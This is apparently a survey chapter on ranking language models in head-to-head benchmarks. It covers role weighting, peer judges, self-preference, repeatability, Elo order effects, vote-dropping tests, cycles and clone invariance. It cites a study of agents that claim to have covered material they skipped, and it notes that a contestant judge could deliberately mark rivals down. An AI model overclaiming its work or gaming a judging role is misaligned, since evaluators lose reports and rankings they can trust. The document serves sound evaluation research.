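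A wide spread in one role's scores may also reflect real differences between models. If models differ more in solving than in writing, it is reasonable for solving to affect the ranking more. Declared weights determine how many author points make up for one lost solver point, while effective weights describe which role did more to produce the ranking. Equal declared weights are defensible as long as the organiser doesn't claim that they give both roles equal influence.

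In MathDuels, though, some of the difference in spread may come from the fit's penalty on extreme difficulties. A stronger penalty would tend to bring the author ratings closer together, reducing the influence of writing even if the declared weights stayed at 50% each.

### Which places depend on the weights?

An organiser can recalculate the ranking under several weights to see which places change. These are the positions of eight MathDuels contestants, calculated from their published ratings.

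| Weight on solving | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 8 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The same three models lead under every weighting, though the top two sometimes swap places. Grok 4.20 can finish anywhere from seventh to last, depending on the weighting. Most of this variation occurs at the extremes, where one role hardly counts. When each role gets between 25% and 75% of the weight, Grok 4.20 stays between 11th and 14th.

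*LivingArena* includes a similar test. It rescales each role score so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, then raises the weight on questioning from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. GPT-5.5 leads in both roles, so it ranks first at every weight.

The other places in the top five change only between the first two steps. DeepSeek V4 Flash is second on answering alone but fifth once questioning counts for 25%. That second place is fragile, since Gemini 3.1 Pro overtakes it on the published role scores once questioning counts for little more than 1%.

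The choice of weights affects the lower ranks more. When the calculation includes all ten models, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks sixth if questioning counts for 25%, eighth at 50% and last at 100%. Weighting the two rescaled role scores equally therefore doesn't reproduce its sixth place in the published joint ranking.

### One score, separate scores or a range

The best reason to publish a single joint score is that it can predict specific outcomes, such as which of two models would do better if they exchanged problems. It also gives a leaderboard one clear order. The main objection is that few people need a model that wins such exchanges. Someone who wants help with homework needs a good solver, and a company that wants practice questions needs a good author.

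Separate role scores let both kinds of user find what they need and show differences that an average hides. In MathDuels, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort and Grok 4.20 have similar joint ratings (1503 and 1485), but Grok is 153 points ahead as a solver and 188 behind as an author. In Environment Duels, Jin and colleagues report separate scores for solving games, writing hard games and writing useful hints, and deliberately do not combine them.

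People still want to know which model won overall when each role is scored separately, and Jin and colleagues also rank the models by "combined capability". For each pair of models, A and B, they subtract B's pass rate on A's games from A's pass rate on B's games. Claude Opus 5 wins all eight of its pairings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes second, partly because it passes 92% of GPT-5.6 Sol's games while GPT-5.6 Sol passes 75% of DeepSeek's.

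This ranking contains role weights too. If *s* is a model's average pass rate on its opponents' games and *q* is their average pass rate on its games, its average margin is

$$s-q=s+(1-q)-1$$

Here 1 − *q* measures how difficult the model's games are for its opponents. The ranking therefore gives solving and difficulty equal weight and excludes hints. Readers who combine published scores may make similar choices without noticing.

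When the intended use is known, basing the weights on it avoids arbitrary choices. *LivingArena* suggests that people who mainly want tasks completed may look at the answering score, while developers and safety testers may also value a model that can find another model's weaknesses. But organisers of public leaderboards rarely know how often their readers need each skill. Whoever chooses the weights could also use them to favour a particular model. For example, a company that wanted GPT-5.4 to come first in MathDuels could give solving 80% of the weight. Announcing the weights before the matches makes this harder.

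When nobody can justify exact weights, an organiser can report each model's best and worst rank across all reasonable weights. If solving counts for between a quarter and three-quarters of the combined score in MathDuels, GPT-5.2 is always third, while Qwen 3.5 ranges from eighth to 11th. Readers can then see which ranks don't depend on the disputed weights. However, someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and wide ranges may leave many models unranked against each other. The ranges also don't include sampling error, which needs its own intervals.

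Organisers should at least publish separate role scores, because readers can calculate any weighted average or range of ranks from them but can't recover them from a joint score. A joint ranking is still useful if the organiser also states the weights and, for close contestants, the weight at which their order would switch. For MathDuels, that means noting beside Gemini's first place that GPT-5.4 would lead if solving counted for more than about 74% of the joint score.

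## Contestants and outside models as examiners and judges

A joint score combines what the contestants do in a match, but it also depends on the examiner, which sets questions for both sides, and the judge, which scores the answers. An organiser can assign these roles to one outside model, a panel, or the contestants themselves.

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) proposed peer examination, in which the contestants examine one another. They first had GPT-4 write 10,000 questions and mark the answers of eight other models. Since a single examiner can't fairly examine itself, they also had Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Vicuna-13B each write 100 questions and mark the other three models' answers.

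Three effects can distort such a test. Examiners may write questions that suit their own strengths, judges may prefer answers from their own or related models, and some judges mark more strictly than others.

### Questions that suit the examiner

Suppose a model knows a lot about medicine and little about law. If it writes the exam, it may ask hard questions about medicine and easy ones about law. It would then beat an equally good model that knows more about law, even if the judge were perfectly fair.

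Bai and colleagues mapped questions from four examiner models by meaning and found that the models produced noticeably different questions about the same subjects. This doesn't show that the questions favoured the models that wrote them. Testing that requires two models to each answer their own questions and the other's.

In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do better on questions they wrote themselves. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku each wrote 30 mathematics questions, then debated both sets before a panel of judges. GPT-4 Turbo won 80.0% of the debates on its own questions and 76.9% on Haiku's. The difference is small, but with so few questions its margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the test could have missed a large advantage for the question writer.

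### A judge's own answers

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated these explanations by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order random.

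Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The ranks below follow from the published averages, and the last column uses scores out of five.

| Model | Average rank from the other seven | Average rank from itself | Own score minus the others' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | −0.75 |
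| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher because it marked other models' answers even more strictly. Comparing raw scores alone would not have shown this self-preference.

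Changing the judge can change the winner. Claude Opus 5 came first when all eight judges counted and would also have come first as the only judge, but GPT-5.6 Terra would have won if it had been the only judge. As a judge, Terra preferred its own answer in 93.7% of its comparisons with rivals. Even if all its losses had been to Opus, it would still have ranked itself above Opus on 56% of the questions.

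A panel dilutes self-preference, since each model casts only one of eight votes on its own answers. Self-preference still affects the ranking here because its size differs between models. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by 2.9 places and Claude Sonnet 5 by only 0.7, whereas equal self-preference across all models would have cancelled out. Sol ranks just above Sonnet when every vote counts and just below it when models' votes on their own answers are excluded.

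Hiding the models' names did not reduce self-preference, which averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names visible on 200 of the questions. The judges must therefore be responding to something in the answers, such as a familiar style. Shared mistakes could also contribute, because a model that wrongly believes a drug is safe may recommend it and then mark that recommendation correct. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear which judges were most accurate.

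Earlier studies found less consistent self-preference. After accounting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. In *UDA* (2025), judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

### Answers from related models

Judges can also favour related models from the same developer. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT rephrased Vicuna's answers, and people selected 100 rewrites that were as good as the originals. GPT-4, which is related to ChatGPT, tended to prefer the rewrites.

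Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this preference in four families of open models. Judges from each family compared answers from all four in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own answers. The table gives each family's win rate, counting a tie as half a win.

| Family | Win rate with a judge from the same family | Average with the other three judges |
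|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with a related judge, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The preference is 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi when different judges assess the same family. Comparing how a single judge treats its own family and the others is misleading, because the families' answers differ in quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so this comparison makes Qwen seem to favour itself by 16 points and Yi by almost zero.

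Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Judges predicted text from their own family better, giving each token a typical probability of 50%, compared with 25% for other families' text. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this association as proof of a cause.

When one judge on a panel was related to one contestant, 18.5% of the verdicts on individual pairs differed from those of a panel balanced across the four families. However, the four families rank in the same order in the table whether or not their related judges count. Many verdicts can change without changing the ranking if the contestants are far enough apart.

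### When severity cancels

Severity is a judge's tendency to give everyone low marks. Suppose that judge *k*'s mark for contestant *c* is the contestant's quality *q*꜀ plus the judge's leniency *h*ₖ, which is low for a strict judge. If all *n* judges mark every contestant, the average mark is

$$\bar s_c=q_c+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}h_k$$

The second term is the same for everyone, so severity can't affect the ranking.

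Peer tests often discard models' marks for themselves because of self-preference. Each contestant then faces a slightly different panel, and the gap between contestants *i* and *j* becomes

$$\bar s_i-\bar s_j=(q_i-q_j)+\frac{h_j-h_i}{n-1}$$

When two contestants grade each other, the stricter one gains an advantage because it never grades its own answers. A contestant could even move up the ranking by deliberately giving all its rivals low marks.

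The 2023 peer examination shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks.

| Contestant | Claude as examiner | ChatGPT as examiner | Bard as examiner | Vicuna as examiner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | – | 98 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| ChatGPT | 41 | – | 100 | 95 | 79 |
| Bard | 41 | 99 | – | 92 | 77 |
| Vicuna | 42 | 98 | 99 | – | 80 |

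Claude gave full marks about 56 percentage points less often than the other examiners. With three examiners per contestant, the formula implies an advantage of about 19 points for Claude, which accounts for nearly all of its lead. When Bai and colleagues rescaled the marks so that each examiner's highest figure became 100, Claude's lead over Vicuna fell from 18 points to 0.4.

Each examiner wrote its own questions, so Claude may have seemed a stricter judge only because its questions were harder. To separate strictness from difficulty, several judges would need to mark the answers to Claude's questions.

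Besides rescaling, an analyst can correct for differences in leniency by estimating each judge's leniency along with the contestants' quality. Asking judges to choose between two answers also works, because a strict judge is strict with both. None of these methods removes a judge's preference for particular contestants.

### Agents-as-Peers: twelve models in every role

In *PeerRank*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had every contestant write questions, answer them and score the answers, a design they also call Agents-as-Peers. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions. All twelve answered all 420 questions, using web search results only for those on current events. Every model then scored every answer from 1 to 10, without web access.

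The judges repeated the scoring under three conditions.

| Order of answers | Names | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Hidden | Final ranking and baseline |
| Random | Visible | Effect of names |
| Fixed | Hidden | Effect of order |

Better-known models tended to score higher when the judges could see their names. In the fixed order, being first added an average of 0.39 points. Most models rated their own answers higher than their peers did on average, but a few rated them the same or lower. The final ranking excludes these self-ratings.

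The judges varied widely in severity, and higher-ranked models tended to give lower marks, with a correlation of about −0.7. Some of this correlation is built into the design, because the best model marks only weaker rivals and the weakest only stronger ones. Discarding self-ratings also helps strict judges in the rankings, as in the 2023 study, but much less with twelve contestants. A judge one point stricter than a rival gains 0.09 points on it. That could still change some rankings, since Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Mistral Large averaged 8.34, 8.33 and 8.31 on questions they had not written.

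On average, models scored only 0.04 points higher on their own questions than on other models' questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 lower. These differences reflect both any advantage from writing the questions and how hard the questions were. If Grok's questions were hard, every model would have done worse on them. A better measure would compare Grok's drop on those questions with the other models' drop. Each model wrote only a twelfth of the exam, so even Gemini's 0.41 points would add only 0.03 to its overall average.

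The twelve examiners' questions were less varied than one might expect. A person who read all 420 found only 346 distinct tasks, and six models had submitted the same puzzle about machines making widgets. Repeats don't favour any contestant, because every contestant answers every question, but they make the exam smaller than it looks.

Margalit and colleagues also compared the scores with answer keys. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, peer scores had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, and self-ratings 0.54. They conclude that models judge their peers much better than themselves. Part of the gap may arise because each model's self-rating comes from a different judge, so differences in strictness don't cancel out.

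### Separating and rotating the roles

In Auto-Arena, an examiner writes the questions, two contestants debate them, and five judges pick the winner. The judges are the highest-ranked models available, excluding the two contestants and models related to them. Because both contestants face the same judges, who choose a winner instead of giving marks, a judge's severity can't favour either side.

The judges read one another's verdicts before they vote. This raised the chance of two judges agreeing from 53% to 64%. It also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.88 to 0.92, but that is weak evidence of better judging because, with only nine models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking can change the correlation by that much.

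The examiner in Auto-Arena also competes, although its instructions don't mention this. Loi, Muià and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBench*, instead draw a new examiner at random from the contestants each round. All the models rate the proposed question, and if it passes, they all answer it and score every answer, including their own. One trial used twelve open models and 40 rounds. If each model is equally likely to be drawn, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one never serves as examiner in a trial of that size.

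AutoBench gives more weight to judges whose own answers have scored well:

$$w_j=\frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Here *c*ⱼ is model *j*'s average score so far. Differences in the judges' severity still cancel, because the same judges score every contestant with the same weights. Self-preference still biases the results, because a model that overrates itself raises its own score and therefore its influence as a judge. The rule also rests on the assumption that models that answer well judge well.

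The full panel's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the models' results on MMLU-Pro, an established exam. The correlation was 0.61 when gpt-oss-20b, the best of the twelve, judged alone. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the correlations were much closer, at 0.63 for the full panel and 0.59 for gpt-oss-20b alone.

### A model that plays the user

Tests of conversation need a user, and organisers often give that role to a model too. In a second experiment, Ansari and colleagues had the same eight models play doctors in 200 consultations. Mistral Small 3.1 played every patient, using private notes about the case. The researchers chose it so that no doctor would be paired with a model from its own family.

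Using the same patient model for every doctor works like using the same judge. A patient that is equally unhelpful to all doctors doesn't affect the ranking, but one that suits a particular doctor does. For example, a patient that volunteers every symptom would help a doctor that asks few questions, while a patient that answers only direct questions would help a more thorough doctor. Ansari and colleagues used only one patient model, so we can't tell from their results whether another would change the ranking.

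The length of the conversation did change the ranking. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first when the judges saw only the first two turns and last when they saw all eight. The later turns depend on what the patient reveals, so the choice of patient model is worth testing. An organiser could do this by having every doctor see patients played by several models.

### Outside judges or peers?

An outside judge has no answers of its own in the contest, but it may know less than the contestants. Bai and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on another model's answers to factual questions and found 18 wrong. They attributed the errors mainly to gaps in GPT-4's knowledge. The problem is hardest to avoid at the top of a leaderboard, where the models best able to judge the leaders are often the ones ranked closest to them.

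A panel of peers is not necessarily better than one strong judge. *An Automatic and Cost-Efficient Peer-Review Framework for Language Generation Evaluation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured how often judges agreed with people about which of two answers was better.

| Judge | Choosing between two answers | Scoring each answer on five levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 77.6% | 66.5% |
| Panel without screening | 74.5% | 70.4% |
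| Panel after screening | 78.0% | 71.2% |

The unscreened panel did worse than GPT-4 at choosing between answers, probably because it included weak judges. Vicuna-7B, for example, agreed with people 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The panel's advantage in scoring may partly come from averaging, which breaks ties between answers that a single judge scores the same. With 100 scoring levels instead of five, the panel's lead over GPT-4 fell from 3.9 percentage points to 1.5.

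The screening used no human verdicts. Judges had to give consistent verdicts when the order of the answers changed, be more confident on easy comparisons than on hard ones, and prefer a relevant answer to a well-written but irrelevant one. These tests check whether a model can judge, but not whether it favours its own answers.

For a contest between leading models, a reasonable compromise is to use capable peers as judges, discard their verdicts on themselves and their relatives, and correct for how harshly each one grades. This removes the most direct conflicts of interest while still drawing on the contestants' knowledge. Some of that knowledge is lost, because neither of the two best models can judge a match between them, and often their closest relatives can't either.

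Even unrelated judges may share blind spots. Loi and colleagues warn that a closed group of models could become an "echo chamber" whose standards drift away from people's, so a peer ranking still needs some checks against human judgements or known answers.

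## Whether a ranking survives repetition, lost data and new opponents

Even with capable judges and balanced roles, a ranking may change when someone reruns the contest. It may also change if an analyst enters the same results in a different order, deletes a few votes or adds a model.

### Running the contest again

The most direct test is to repeat every match with the same models, settings and rules. Henniger and Poesia did this in The Token Games, where models take turns writing and solving puzzles. Their 18 models formed 306 pairings, counting each pair twice because either model could write the first puzzle. Each pairing met three times, for 918 duels.

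In 61% of the pairings, all three duels had the same result. In 17.6%, each model won at least once. In the other 21%, one model won one or two duels and the rest were draws.

| Model | Final place | Same result three times | Won and lost the same pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 88% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 44% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 44% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 53% | 32% |
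| GPT-4o | 18 | 97% | 0% |

The best and worst models had the most repeatable results because most of their duels were one-sided. Models in the middle met more opponents of about their own strength.

Whole tournaments were more repeatable than single duels, since each model played 34 duels per tournament and much of the luck averaged out. The rankings from the three tournaments had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with one another. For *n* models whose places differ by *d*ᵢ between two rankings, the correlation is

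$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With 18 models, a correlation of 0.95 means that the squared differences in rank add up to about 48, so a typical model moved by one or two places.

Combining the three tournaments makes the ranking more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the combined ranking's correlation with a ranking from three new tournaments would be 3 × 0.95 / (1 + 2 × 0.95) = 0.98. Henniger and Poesia conclude that a single tournament would have been enough to recover the ranking, at a third of the total cost of about $2,400.

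The general order of the ranking is stable, but some individual places are not. In random re-draws of the duels, the top two models kept their order in 97% of the samples, but the top three were the same models in only 61%. The field included models as weak as GPT-4o, which finished about 1,600 Elo points behind the winner. Such wide gaps raise the correlation between rankings, so a tournament among the leading models alone would probably be less repeatable.

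*The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6%. Most of the inconsistency came from 15 of the 29 questions, where the flip rate averaged 23.6%, compared with 2.9% on the other 14.

These figures overstate how inconsistent the judges are when the same comparison is repeated exactly, because the order of the answers was random in each trial. A judge that always picked the first answer would be completely predictable but still have a flip rate of about 50%. The answers were also deliberately close in quality. With the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

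Taking a majority of several verdicts helps, but with diminishing returns. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. Reaching 90% agreement took three verdicts, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 less consistent questions, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts, and even 50 were too few for 95%.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* therefore recommends at least ten verdicts per comparison. It calculates that a benchmark with 100 questions and one verdict each would contain about 14 wrong outcomes, enough to reverse close rankings. But those errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If half the questions have a flip rate of 3% and the other half 24%, the number of wins in a single run is typically about three above or below its average.

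For a ranking, it is usually better to use extra judge calls on new questions than on repeated verdicts. Suppose an organiser can collect 1,100 verdicts on two closely matched models. Asking 100 questions and averaging 11 verdicts on each gives a 95% margin of error of about ±8 percentage points with these flip rates. Asking 1,100 questions once each gives ±3 points. Repeating verdicts makes more sense when questions are scarce or when the organiser needs to know the right verdict on a particular pair.

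A more recent judge was much more consistent on a different task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 runs in which an agent had not covered all the material it was supposed to check. The judge decided whether the agent admitted this, didn't mention it or claimed to have covered everything. All eight repeated verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Sorting one report into three categories may be easier than choosing between two good answers, so these results don't show that newer judges are as consistent in head-to-head comparisons.

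### Entering the results in another order

Sequential Elo ratings can change even when the matches and verdicts stay the same. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three start at 1500, and *K*, which limits how far one result can move a rating, is 32. The table shows the final ratings for three ways of entering these results.

| Order of entry | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
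| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 1498.50 | 1500.74 | 1500.77 | C |
| B beats C, C beats A, A beats B | 1500.77 | 1498.50 | 1500.74 | A |
| C beats A, A beats B, B beats C | 1500.74 | 1500.77 | 1498.50 | B |

Whoever wins the last match comes first, because by then the eventual winner has the lower rating and the win counts as an upset.

A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three contestants equal strength in every case because it maximises the product of the results' probabilities, which does not depend on their order.

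The differences in the table are tiny, but they don't disappear with more data. Take two contestants whose true chance of winning is *p* for one and 1 − *p* for the other. Each result adds random noise with a variance of 4*K*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the gap between their ratings. It also closes a fraction of any existing error, about 2*Kp*(1 − *p*) ln(10)/400. After many matches the two effects balance, and the gap has a standard deviation of roughly

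$$\sqrt{\frac{400K}{\ln 10}}\approx 13\sqrt K$$

This formula does not include the number of matches. With *K* = 16, the typical error is about 53 points whether there are a thousand results or a million, because the final ratings depend mainly on the last few dozen results. A model that wins 55% of its matches against another has a true lead of 35 points, so it would finish behind in about a quarter of possible sequences of results.

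*Elo Uncovered* found the same pattern in simulations of 1,000 matches. Ratings from a single sequence were fairly stable when one model won at least 60% of the time, but unstable when the models were nearly equal. The same was true of human votes. Flan-T5-XXL beat Flan-T5-XL by 64% to 36% and stayed ahead in the ratings. Two Dolly models split their votes 51% to 49%, and their order depended on the settings.

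The paper recommends averaging the ratings over at least 100 random sequences. With *K* = 16, this would cut the typical error from 53 points to about 5. Lowering *K* also reduces the noise, but the ratings take longer to reach the right level. In one simulation, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. With *K* = 1, B finished 20 points above A even after averaging over 100 sequences, while with *K* = 16, A finished 7 points above B.

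Daynauth and colleagues argue that averaging is not enough. They twice averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 sequences of the same 2,858 comparisons, and two models changed places between the runs. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each average has an error of less than one point by the formula above, so the two models must have been almost tied.

The comparison between Elo and Bradley–Terry is more informative. It used groups of three models in which the first won most of its comparisons with the second, and the second won most of its comparisons with the third. On Chatbot Arena data, Bradley–Terry ranked 77% of these groups in that order and Elo ranked 68%. On a smaller dataset with evenly distributed pairings, the figures were 57% for Bradley–Terry and 53% for Elo.

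Bradley–Terry avoids Elo's dependence on the order in which matches are entered, but Elo better predicted how many matches each model would win in Arena data not used for fitting. Elo scored 0.90 out of 1, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Elo's better score to the uneven pairings.

### Removing a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how few votes must be removed to change a ranking. They call the top *k* places robust at level α if removing any share of the votes up to α leaves the same models in those places. For example, first place is robust at 1% if the same model stays in first place no matter which votes are removed, up to 1% of the total.

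Checking every possible set of votes is impossible. Chatbot Arena's 57,477 votes contain more than 1.6 billion pairs, and there are far more sets of larger sizes. The test therefore uses an approximation to find promising votes.

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Choose two models with close ratings, one inside the top *k* and one outside.
2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between the two models would change without it.
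3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, up to the limit, and fit the model again.
4. If the two models have changed places, the ranking is not robust. Otherwise, try the next closest pair.

Step 3 recalculates the ranking exactly, so any change of places the test finds is real. A ranking that passes may still not be robust, because the approximation in step 2 can miss the most damaging set of votes.

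Removing upsets changes ratings the most, because the fit matches each model's expected wins to its actual wins. If a model lost a match it had a 95% chance of winning, removing that loss leaves it 0.95 wins ahead of expectation, and its rating rises until expected and actual wins match again. Removing a loss to an equal opponent leaves it only 0.5 wins ahead.

The table shows how many votes were enough to change which model ranked first, and how often the leader stayed first when Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random.

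| Source of votes | Judge | Votes removed to change the leader | Share | Leader unchanged after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 100% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 100% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100% |
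| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% | 100% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 100% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Removing three votes changed which model held fifth place.

Two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are practically tied. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, mostly against opponents of about its own strength. Removing two losses to much weaker models would raise its rating by only about a quarter of an Elo point. This result matters little for a leaderboard that reports a gap that small as a tie.

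Chatbot Arena used confidence intervals to form groups of tied models, and Huang and colleagues also tested those groups. Changing the top group took only 29 votes, or 0.05% of the data. This is partly because the cut-off is fixed, so a small shift can make two intervals overlap.

The data-dropping test removes only votes that favour one side, so it shows whether a result depends on a few unusual votes. A bootstrap interval re-draws the data at random, so unusual votes for and against a model tend to cancel out. The bootstrap also assumes that votes are independent, which they may not be if the same person votes many times.

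The percentage of votes that must be removed to erase a lead can be lower in a larger dataset, even when the statistical evidence for the leader is equally strong. A low percentage therefore does not prove that a lead is due to chance. If two models meet in 10,000 votes without ties, a lead equal to its 95% margin of error is about 196 votes, and removing 196 of the leader's wins, or about 2% of the data, would erase it. With a million votes, a lead equal to its margin of error is about 1,960 votes, or 0.2% of the data.

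This makes it hard to compare the rows of the table. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was the most robust because it used expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But it also had fewer votes and only six models, which may have been further apart in strength, and Huang and colleagues find that robustness depends on the gap between ratings. Neither human nor model judges gave consistently more robust rankings.

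The practical danger comes from careless or hostile voters, since exactly the two most damaging votes are unlikely to be lost by accident. Huang and colleagues cite Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), who showed that a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. They also cite Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), who found that replacing 10% of the votes with random ones could move two models by up to five places.

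### Cycles and baselines

Changing the opponents can alter a ranking even when every result is accurate. The clearest case is a cycle, such as the three results in the Elo example. No ranking fits all three, so each contestant's place depends on which opponents it meets most often.

Xu and colleagues (2025), who also measured how answer order affects cycles, looked for cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval. This benchmark ranks models by their win rate against a fixed opponent, called the baseline. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, three models of clearly different strength formed a cycle on 4.0% of the prompts, and three similar models on 8.5%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was between 21% and 23% in every group they tested. Flipping a coin for each pair would give a rate of 25%.

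Cycles on single prompts mostly cancelled out across the whole benchmark. When the judge saw each pair in both orders, none of the 1,140 groups of three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates. A few groups did when the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order.

A ranking can depend on the baseline even without cycles. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ranks four percentage points above GPT-4o if Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, but the two tie if either of them is the baseline.

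Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same place in any two rankings. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since small errors can reorder models with similar win rates, and the study doesn't separate chance from the effect of changing the baseline.

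Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model removes the need to choose a baseline. It also brought the ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's. With a correction for answer length, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964 and Kendall's tau from 0.82 to 0.86. However, this method requires many more comparisons. Xu and colleagues reduce the number by pairing a new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes about five pairings and gives nearly the same ranking.

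In Environment Duels, where models write text games for one another, Jin and colleagues found no cycles among the 84 possible groups of three from nine models. No model lost to one that ranked below it. If coin flips had decided the duels, about 21 of the groups would have been cycles, and the chance of having none would have been about one in 190,000.

Each duel compares the two models' pass rates on each other's games, which makes cycles less likely. If, as in the MathDuels calculation, a pass rate were the player's ability minus the difficulty of the opponent's games, the model with the higher sum of its ability and the difficulty of its own games would always win, so a cycle would be impossible. Cycles could arise only if some models were unusually good or bad at particular opponents' games. The result shows that any such effects were too small to outweigh the overall differences among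 these nine models. New models with more specialised strengths could still form cycles.

### Adding a copy of a contestant

Adding an exact copy of a contestant provides no new information about the others, so it should not change their order. Game theorists call this property clone invariance, and average win rates don't have it.

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. Each has an average win rate of 50%. Now someone enters a second copy of C, which scores 50% against the original.

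| Contestant | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 43% |
| B | 50% | 57% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

B takes the lead because it now meets two opponents it usually beats, while A meets two that usually beat it. If every pair plays the same number of matches, a Bradley–Terry fit also puts B first. But a copy can change the others' ratings only to the extent that the results don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If the model described the results exactly, the same strengths would still explain all of them after the copy was added.

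Developers could exploit a ranking that lacks this property. Huang and colleagues cite Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2024), who showed how to do this on benchmarks that rank models by how many others they outscore. Adding several slightly weaker versions of a model raises its position because the original outscores them all.

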